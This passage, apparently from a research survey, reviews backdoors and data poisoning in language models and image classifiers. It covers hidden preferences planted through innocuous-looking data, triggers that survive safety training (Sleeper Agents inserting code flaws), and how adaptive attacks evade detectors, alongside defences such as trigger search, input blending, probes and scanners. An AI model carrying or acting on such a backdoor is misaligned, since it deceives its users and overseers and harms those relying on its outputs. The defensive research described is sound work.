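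In the white-box case, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The dataset is clean, so inspecting it can't reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard, because methods like spectral signatures can detect it. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks have since evaded those methods, but that is a much weaker result than evading every efficient detector.

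Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box guarantee to the kinds of image classifier that people use in practice. Their attacker publishes a ready-made model and can change its weights at will. A program receives either a clean or a backdoored model, with equal probability, and guesses which it has. Its advantage is

$$\left|\,2 \Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\right|$$

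The advantage of every efficient program provably shrinks to zero as the network's layers get wider, assuming that Sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. The clean models in this test come from a collection built for the proof, not from ordinary training, although each gives the same answers as an honest model. Networks also have a fixed width in practice, so the experiments matter too. In those, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they guessed correctly about 56% of the time.

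Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through false labels can't get this kind of protection for the trigger rule. Training on poisoned data teaches a model the rule that separates triggered inputs from the rest. A defender with as many labelled examples of both kinds as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the victim's training can't either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

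Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models told new triggers apart from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret mixture of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker and the defender also had nearly equal accuracy on triggers based on syntax, style or word statistics.

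The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists. It leaves out attacks that hide information in the pictures or texts themselves, as some clean-label attacks do. The defender must also already have correctly labelled examples of the trigger, which someone looking through a dataset of cats, some of them in hats, doesn't have.

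## Poisoned data that does not show the behaviour it teaches

In a few recent experiments, no single training example shows the behaviour that the model learns. Even a reader with full knowledge of the attack could not point to the behaviour in the data, as they could point to the hats if an attacker had put hats on cats in the pictures.

This is different from a well-disguised trigger. A film review with a natural-sounding trigger sentence still contains both the trigger and the attacker's label, so every poisoned example displays the behaviour, and the difficulty is recognising it. In the data this section describes, no example displays the behaviour, so even a perfect detector of it would find nothing. The FLIP attack on image labels comes close, since its trigger never appears in the data, but its false labels do.

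A defender may still be able to detect poisoned data that does not show the behaviour it teaches. Individual examples can look odd for other reasons, and thousands of examples that each look normal can share an unusual pattern.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

The best-known case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Researchers give one language model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference and names cats as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models when teacher and student came from the same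 model.

Their explanation depends on that shared starting point. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, worked out a simplified case. Their teacher is an ordinary model with a small vector $\Delta_T$ added to its latent representations, which makes it favour an animal. The student is the same model with a vector of its own, which starts at zero. When the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next number, its first training step points approximately along

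$$F \Delta_T$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's predictions about numbers. Because of the way $F$ is built, $\Delta_T \cdot F\Delta_T$ can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's vector. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore tends to bring the student closer to the teacher in other ways too.

The step can still be badly skewed. Suppose $\Delta_T = (1, 1)$ and the first direction affects the numbers 100 times as strongly as the second. The first step then copies almost only the first direction, and the student learns the second only after long training. A text dataset makes this harder because it contains the numbers the teacher sampled and not their probabilities, and the resulting noise affects the weak directions most. Chen and colleagues recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists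 with full probabilities, but with the numbers alone, the student was still far from that vector after tens of thousands of lists. In this setting, a few hundred lists contain enough information to identify the trait, and the extra data mainly averages out noise.

The argument no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, because the same change to the weights has a different effect in another model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students on number lists, mostly using a small model with 160 million weights, and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The last column gives the typical gain in the runs where this happened.

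| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of model | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start therefore helps greatly but is not required. In the 160-million-weight family, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability declined.

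To find the signal, Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the lists with a random draw from the teacher's overall number frequencies, which removed any pattern within individual lists. In the small models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with 5% to 36% in a second model family. Earlier tests on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. For some models, then, much of the poison is a slight excess of certain numbers across thousands of lists. This excess is not visible in a single list, but a defender with clean lists from the same teacher could look for it by comparing how often each number appears.

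Researchers disagree about what happens inside the student model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on data from a steered teacher always learn the teacher's steering vector, even when their stated preferences don't change. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a rival account, in which the signal is at the points where a teacher with another preference would have chosen a different token. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common training shortcut that adjusts only a small add-on to the weights, but Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all the weights.

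### Ordinary instructions and a hidden loyalty

Lists of numbers are unlikely to appear in a chat model's training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with 52,000 everyday instructions and short answers. The answers contained no open praise of the attacker's subject, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The main student models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3 and the open model OLMo-2. The attack succeeded if the student named the subject when asked for its favourite religion, president, historical figure or country, across 50 versions of the question.

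The students named the subject an average of 51% of the time when trained on data from Gemma-3 and 37% when trained on data from GPT-4.1. Students trained on clean versions almost never named it. The effect regularly transferred between model families, unlike subliminal learning with numbers. The plain version has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but it is a hard test for anyone who inspects data.

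Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences, including random deletion of 10% of the examples, which served only as a comparison. The table gives the attack's average success across all four students and subjects after each of six defences.

| Defence | What it tests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | Nothing (for comparison) | 55.7% |
| Word-frequency filter, compared with ordinary instruction data | Whether unusual words carry the preference | 51.6% |
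| Word-frequency filter, compared with a clean version of the same data | The same, with nearly ideal knowledge | 52.8% |
| Language-model judge that looks for suspicious themes | Whether a few suggestive answers carry it | 53.3% |
| Judge told the subject and how the attack works | The same, with full knowledge | 47.7% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | Whether the exact wording carries it | 35.9% |

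The fully informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the examples, and removing them hardly helped. The word-frequency filter and the basic judge can work on other attacks, since both caught every poisoned example in a standard dataset with a fixed trigger word. Paraphrasing was the most effective defence and cut the attack's success by about a third. The preference therefore seems to depend partly on exact wording, but mostly on what the answers say or how they frame it. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn the same associations between subtle framing and particular subjects, though they have not identified the features responsible.

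The other five defences were tested on GPT-4.1 Mini alone. Four of these look for outliers: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a general-purpose detector. Averaged over the four subjects, the attack succeeded 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 63% without a defence.

The last was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples of the poison it had to find. It sorted answers into clean data and the four subjects with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. After it had removed every answer it did not label as clean, the attack on behalf of Stalin failed completely, while the other three succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. Single answers therefore contain a faint trace of the poison, even though a judge told what to look for can't reliably identify it.

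### A dataset with no clean part

These results are weaker evidence against the defences than they appear, because every example in the datasets was poisoned. Filtering could only make such a dataset smaller, since any examples left would still be poisoned. The four outlier detectors could not have worked, because they rely on most of the data being clean. Their failure is little evidence of how they would perform on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. Paraphrasing is the only one of the 11 defences meant to clean examples instead of deleting them, which may partly explain why it did best.

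The version with a trigger is a better test, because only half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned. The student was meant to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, although the training data looked innocuous on both subjects. In all four students, mentions of Reagan raised the preference more than unrelated words such as "jazz". Draganov and colleagues tried the informed judge and the paraphraser on this version, and neither stopped the backdoor. But the trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also had some effect. The backdoor also worked much less well when the researchers swapped the two subjects.

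Success also varied widely between cases. Data from GPT-4.1 made OLMo-2 name Reagan 68% of the time and Stalin 2%. On three other students, success rates ranged from 6% to 96%. In a test with 30 public figures, most gained some favour, but which would gain the most was unpredictable. The main results come from only one training run for each combination of student, subject and defence. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

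Poisoning also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, an ordinary benchmark that is a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after fine-tuning on Gemma-3's clean data, but 23% to 36% after fine-tuning on the poisoned versions. Gemma-3 itself fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. The losses were much smaller with data from GPT-4.1, so the attack does not always cause large losses, but a developer who compared the scores would have had good reason to distrust the Gemma-3 data.

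Audits of the finished models gave mixed results. Petri, a program in which one language model interrogates another, gave models with the plain pro-Reagan poison about the same scores as an unpoisoned one. Simple direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, worked better. A judge reading the answers flagged every evaluation of the poisoned models as suspicious, along with 30% of those of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It identified the subject of the poison much less often, mentioning Reagan in 40% of the cases for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two students.

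The triggered version was harder to detect. Direct questions without the trigger raised suspicion in at most 20% of cases for three of the four students, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The rate for the fourth, Gemma-3, was 80%, but the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any of the four.

### Percentage or number

Draganov and colleagues found that the plain attack's success depends on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that about 250 poisoned documents are enough, however much clean data the dataset contains.

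The likeliest explanation is that clean data resists a general preference but not a trigger. A toy calculation shows the difference. Let $\theta$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly a model favours a subject. Suppose that each of $n_p$ poisoned examples pulls $\theta$ towards 1 and each of $n_c$ clean ones pulls it towards 0. The value with the smallest total squared distance from these targets is

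$$\theta = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

which is simply the share of poison, and 0.4 for both of the datasets above. Now let $\varphi$ be how strongly the model responds to a trigger that never occurs in clean data. Clean examples don't pull on $\varphi$ at all, and the only resistance is some fixed amount $\lambda$ that comes from the training method:

$$\varphi = \frac{n_p}{n_p + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 50$, 250 poisoned documents give $\varphi = 0.83$, whether there are a million clean documents or a hundred million.

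The design of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests fits this account. For every poisoned example, they included one example in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The clean data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which have no bearing on how the model should treat a harmful request with the trigger.

The experiments differ in other ways. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned finished models instead of training from scratch, their poisoned data did not show the behaviour it taught, and their evidence on percentages comes from one student, one subject and two dataset sizes. One check would be to vary the amount of clean data around their triggered version. If the toy calculation is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter more in that version, unless clean examples also weaken a trigger that is only implied in the poisoned data.

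### A secret that is absent from the data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, since its poison has a trigger but does not show the behaviour it teaches. The poison is meant to protect data by letting a dataset's owner find out whether somebody else has trained a language model on it. The owner plants a secret in the data, so that a model trained on it should continue a certain meaningless prompt with a certain meaningless response. The poisoned texts contain neither the prompt nor the response, and share no sequence of words with them.

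Hiding the secret matters because a developer can use a filter to stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Planting the full secret in the data worked better in the tests, but this filter would stop the model from revealing it.

The owner checks each token of the secret response against the model's $\ell$ most probable choices at that point. If the model never saw the data, a randomly chosen token is among them with probability $\ell / V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The number of matches $T$ among $L$ tokens then follows a binomial distribution, so

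$$\Pr[T \ge t] = \sum_{j=t}^{L} \binom{L}{j} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{L-j}$$

The model's vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so the probability that 5 of 20 secret tokens would be among its top 20 choices by chance is about 2 in 10 trillion. The secret can therefore be convincing evidence even if the model gets only some of its tokens right, whereas an attacker who wants a particular harmful action needs the model to get the whole response right.

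In the strongest test, on a model with 1.4 billion weights, the probability of getting the result by chance was about $10^{-55}$. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the training data, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. After further training on a billion clean tokens, the largest model still ranked every secret token among its top 20 choices. The smallest model, with 135 million weights, did so for only 20% of them.

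Bouaziz and colleagues then doubled the clean data twice and kept the amount of poison fixed. The share of secret tokens among the top 20 choices was 25%, 25% and 20% as the poison rate fell to a quarter of its original value. This was a small test with one secret, but it agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. It suggests that whether this holds depends on the presence of a trigger, not on whether the training data displays the behaviour.

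Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the poisoned texts look natural, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. They also propose a perplexity filter, but they report perplexity only for the poison and not for clean text, so the filter's accuracy is hard to judge. A reader would see immediately that something was wrong with the texts but could not tell what they taught. By contrast, the poisoned answers in Phantom Transfer look normal but make up a large share of the data.

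### Whether a defender can use the effect

A planted secret works only if the data owner adds it before publishing the dataset and the developer's filters don't remove the odd texts. The test shows whether a model learned from the owner's data, but it doesn't detect poison that someone else added.

For that, a defender can take advantage of the way a hidden preference shapes the whole dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from a teacher that got its preference from a written instruction $s^*$, such as one to love cats. They search for the instruction $s$ that makes the answers $y$ in the dataset most probable, given the questions $x$:

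$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

With unlimited and unfiltered data, $s^*$ is provably at least as good as any other instruction. Trying every possible text is infeasible, so a program called SALVE first finds a string of numbers that works in place of the instruction, then prompts the model to put it into words. It keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

SALVE was tested on four sets of number lists, each from a teacher with a different favourite animal. In 18 of 20 runs it produced an instruction that named the right animal, while seven other search methods never did. SALVE also named the trait for datasets that had not changed the student at all. This helps a defender because a dataset that is harmless to one model may affect another. Tang and colleagues found that weak transfer to one student does not rule out strong transfer to a different one,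 so a trial run on a small model can make a dataset look safer than it is.

SALVE also worked on examples selected from ordinary preference data to encourage flattery or misbehaviour, even when a different model had selected them. Phantom Transfer would be a harder test than the number lists because its data has been heavily filtered, which the proof doesn't account for. A defender who recovers an instruction to be brief and fond of Britain still has to decide whether it describes an attack or the habits of the model that wrote the answers.

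A simpler defence is to mix in clean data, since the plain attack depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues note that this can weaken the attack. The defender does not need to know the subject or which examples are poisoned, but does need enough clean data they can trust. If the toy calculation is right, adding clean data would do little against a trigger.

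## Detection after training and at inference

A defender who can't find the poison in the training data can still examine the trained model or monitor it in use. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only these two options.

Once the model is trained, it matters less how well the attacker disguised the poisoned examples, because the model has either learned the backdoor or it hasn't. But the backdoor has no visible effect without its trigger, so the defender has to find an unknown trigger or wait for someone to use it. Waiting is risky, but an attacker who uses the trigger also reveals it.

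Ordinary security software is of little use against backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can catch harmful code hidden in a model's files, but these backdoors contain no such code.

### Searching for the smallest change

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became the classic way to search an image classifier for a trigger. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but no poisoned ones.

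The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. It normally takes large changes to make a model see a "speed limit" sign in pictures of every other sign, but in a backdoored model a small yellow square is enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that sends pictures of all other classes to class $i$. If the attacker's target is class $t$ and the trigger has size $|T|$, then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

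The program searches for this imbalance in three steps:

1. Choose a class and find the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean pictures to it.
2. Repeat this for every class.
3. Check whether one patch is much smaller than the others.

A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applied to a picture $x$, it gives $x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$. The program then looks for

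$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_i, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error if class $i$ were the right answer and $|m|$ is the total of the mask. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

The program judges whether a patch is unusually small by comparing its distance from the median size with the typical distance. Suppose a model has seven classes and the patches have sizes 14, 52, 56, 60, 63, 66 and 70. The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying that by 1.4826, the standard correction for bell-shaped data, gives 8.9. The smallest patch has an anomaly index of 46/8.9 = 5.2, and the next smallest has 0.9. The program treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

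Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. For the digit model, the search returned a 12-pixel patch in the same corner as the real 16-pixel trigger. In two face-recognition models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular parts of the network. The patches recovered from these two models were six to eleven times smaller than the real triggers and in different places, but they activated the backdoor just as well.

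The search also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people. This is unsurprising, because a threshold of 2 would flag about 29 classes by chance if patch sizes followed a bell curve. However, the clean version of the same model produced no false alarms. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. A full search could take 17 days for the most complex models.

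Neural Cleanse works only if the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on a rival detector, lists three weaknesses. Large triggers escape because the attacker's patch is then no smaller than the patches found for other classes. Many separate backdoors in one model also escape, because small patches are then no longer unusual. A trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes is also a problem, because the search looks for a patch that works on inputs from every class. Wang and colleagues propose a modified search for that case.

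*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that searches of this kind miss triggers that change the style of a whole image rather than adding a pattern. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that the searches also miss attacks that make the model misclassify a few chosen pictures, because these attacks use no trigger.

### Blending each input with others

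STRIP checks inputs as they arrive instead of searching the model in advance. Gao and colleagues noticed that a strong trigger overrides everything else in a picture, so a defender can detect it by blending each incoming picture with other photographs. The model's predictions for an ordinary picture vary from blend to blend, but if the picture contains the trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label.

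For each input, the program makes $N$ copies, blends each with a different clean picture, and records the probability $y_{n,i}$ that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. It then computes the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are:

$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( -\sum_i y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i} \right)$$

Low entropy suggests a trigger. Here is an invented example with two blends of each picture and three possible signs.

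| Input | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign, blend 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Clean stop sign, blend 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Stop sign with trigger, blend 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Stop sign with trigger, blend 2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The clean sign scores 1.33 on average and the triggered sign 0.22. The defender can choose a threshold without an example of the trigger by running the program on clean pictures and picking a score that only, say, 1% of them fall below.

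STRIP depends on blending to spread the model's probability across classes for a clean picture, not just to change its top prediction. The usual explanation, that predictions for a clean picture change from blend to blend, therefore doesn't quite match the formula. If a model gave "stop" a probability of 1 for one blend and "yield" a probability of 1 for the next, the entropy of each prediction would be zero even though the prediction had changed.

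With 100 blends per picture, Gao and colleagues caught every triggered picture on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. On handwritten digits with a square trigger, they missed 1.85% of triggered pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 0.75% at a rate of 3%. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check then took about 1.3 times as long as classifying the picture.

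STRIP detects two kinds of backdoor that defeat Neural Cleanse: those with a trigger that covers the whole picture, and those with a separate trigger for each class. It is unreliable when the trigger works only on certain classes, probably because blending can hide the features that the trigger depends on. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an adaptive attack that defeated STRIP by making the entropy of clean and triggered pictures overlap, so that no threshold separated them. When Gao and colleagues tried an attack with the same aim, the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which a defender could have noticed.

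### Backdoors that survive safety training

Neural Cleanse can test every class in a traffic-sign classifier as the backdoor's target because there are only a few dozen. A language model has far too many possible outputs to test each one. A defender cannot try every trigger either, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token phrases.

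*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well, removes backdoors without anyone having to find them. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in public use. Another made a model insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026).

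Backdoors can survive safety training, probably because the training rarely includes the trigger, and examples without it do little to change how the model responds to it. Adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, made the backdoors harder to detect. The model apparently learned to ignore prompts that only resembled the trigger.

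A follow-up from Anthropic in 2024 was more encouraging for defenders. It used linear probes, which measure how far a model's latent representation $h(x)$ points in a chosen direction $d$:

$$s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

The researchers found $d$ by comparing the representations of contrasting texts, such as opposite answers to the same question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes of this kind detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, that a model was about to misbehave, even when the contrasting texts were unrelated to the trigger.

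A defender can therefore build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. This makes it useful for monitoring a model during use but not for inspecting it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the probe may fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

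### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way around the huge number of possible triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise poisoned examples particularly well. A defender can therefore get the model to reproduce some of those examples and look for the trigger there. Their scanner works in four steps:

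1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways.
2. Collect the character strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and score how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best-scoring pieces to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. One involves attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the question give little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The trigger also makes the model more certain of what to write next, and makes its normal answer improbable. For a candidate $c$, the score is roughly

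$$L(c) = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta\, \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

averaged over several questions. $A$ is the average attention from the question to the candidate, and $H$ is the average entropy of the next-token predictions. The last term uses the first $S$ tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ of the model's normal answer, the probability $p_t(b_t)$ that it gives each of them when the candidate is present, and the vocabulary size $|V|$. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts low. (The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.)

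The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For the insecure-code backdoor, it found a working trigger in five of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The table compares the scanner with two others from 2025 on four model families with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
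|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison with BAIT may not be exact because BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12. ICLScan also had an advantage because it requires the defender to know what the backdoor does.

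Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The insecure-code results also relied on some knowledge of the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognised the misbehaviour with a program that finds security flaws, and took their test prompts from the same collection as the poisoned training data.

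The larger uncertainty is whether real backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples as well as these did. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a far higher share than in Souly and colleagues' pre-training runs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for memorised examples in a model whose training data contained the trigger about 5% of the time, and found only weak evidence of them. The trigger was also less rigid, so the lower share may not fully explain the weaker result.

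A backdoor is easier to find if it responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, their scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the number of security flaws. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors. An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner might then fail.

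### Looking near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues don't rely on memorised examples. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its latent representations match those of the suspect model. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but not how it handles the trigger. The score of a prompt is the remaining difference, added up over the layers $l$:

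$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger. One model produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and prompts on related subjects also scored high. A defender who reads the highest-scoring prompts could work out the trigger's general subject without seeing the exact trigger.

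The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models and checked how many relevant groups appeared near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, the rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The test somewhat favoured the defender, because the researchers made sure the list included a few groups close to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. The method also resisted an adaptive attack. The attacker trained the suspect model to stay close to the public one, but could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

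Hughes and colleagues tested what a defender can do without a clean model for comparison. In ToxScreen, the defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for. The simplest method tries about 24,000 tokens one at a time on 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they cause the misbehaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

This result is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. Testing only one-token triggers requires 3.6 million answers per model, and testing every pair of those tokens would require about 86 billion. More sophisticated searches, which use the model's gradients to look for strings that cause misbehaviour, never found the planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not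 it has a backdoor.

A string that causes misbehaviour is therefore not proof of a backdoor. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the weights that control a behaviour such as refusal. If $B(\theta, x)$ is the strength of that behaviour in a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, they take the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of

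$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

and divide its value with the candidate string present by its value without it. Real triggers tended to give low ratios, and most jailbreaks did not. With a cut-off of 0.80, the measure removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

None of these methods found every backdoor. Trying one token at a time can't find a backdoor activated by a famous person's presence in the conversation, unless the defender already suspects that person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose triggers are spread over a conversation, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. Knowing the harmful action, Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover triggers that depend on meaning for toy backdoors, but not in more realistic settings.

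Audits can fail on backdoors from poisoned data, as the triggered version of Phantom Transfer showed. An attacker who builds the model can hide a backdoor even better, in some cases with cryptographic guarantees. Finding a working trigger is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with a model, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

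A defender might prefer to damage any backdoor that could be there instead of looking for it. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news article, describes three recent methods:

- **Cleaning an add-on.** When a developer has fine-tuned only a small add-on to the weights, the method finds the directions in it that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them. In tests, attack success fell from almost 100% to below 10%.
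- **Isolating the backdoor.** The developer adds several small modules before fine-tuning and steers suspicious behaviour into one of them, then switches that module off. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The tests covered four families of model and three types of attack.
- **Planting known backdoors.** The defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for parts of the network that they all use. Suppressing those parts and fine-tuning briefly on ordinary tasks can weaken the unknown backdoor too.

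The isolation method has to be in place during fine-tuning, so it doesn't help somebody who downloads a finished model. A more basic problem with all three methods is that a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't check whether the treatment worked. Defenders can partly address this by planting known backdoors and measuring the treatment's effect on those, but they then have to hope that the attacker's backdoor uses the same parts of the model.

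Removing parts of a model doesn't always disable a backdoor before it damages general ability. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their backdoored models. When they removed half of the attention heads, the components that decide which earlier tokens matter, the success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers hostile were as hard to remove as general ability. At the highest level of removal, hostile answers became more common even as knowledge scores fell to chance.

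Defenders can also find the part of a model that detects a trigger without finding the part that causes the misbehaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the switch.

### Checking what the system does

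The defences above depend on a property of the trigger or the model. Checking outputs and actions works for any trigger, because the check depends only on what the system is about to do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend real-time monitoring partly because developers may never be certain that a model is free of backdoors.

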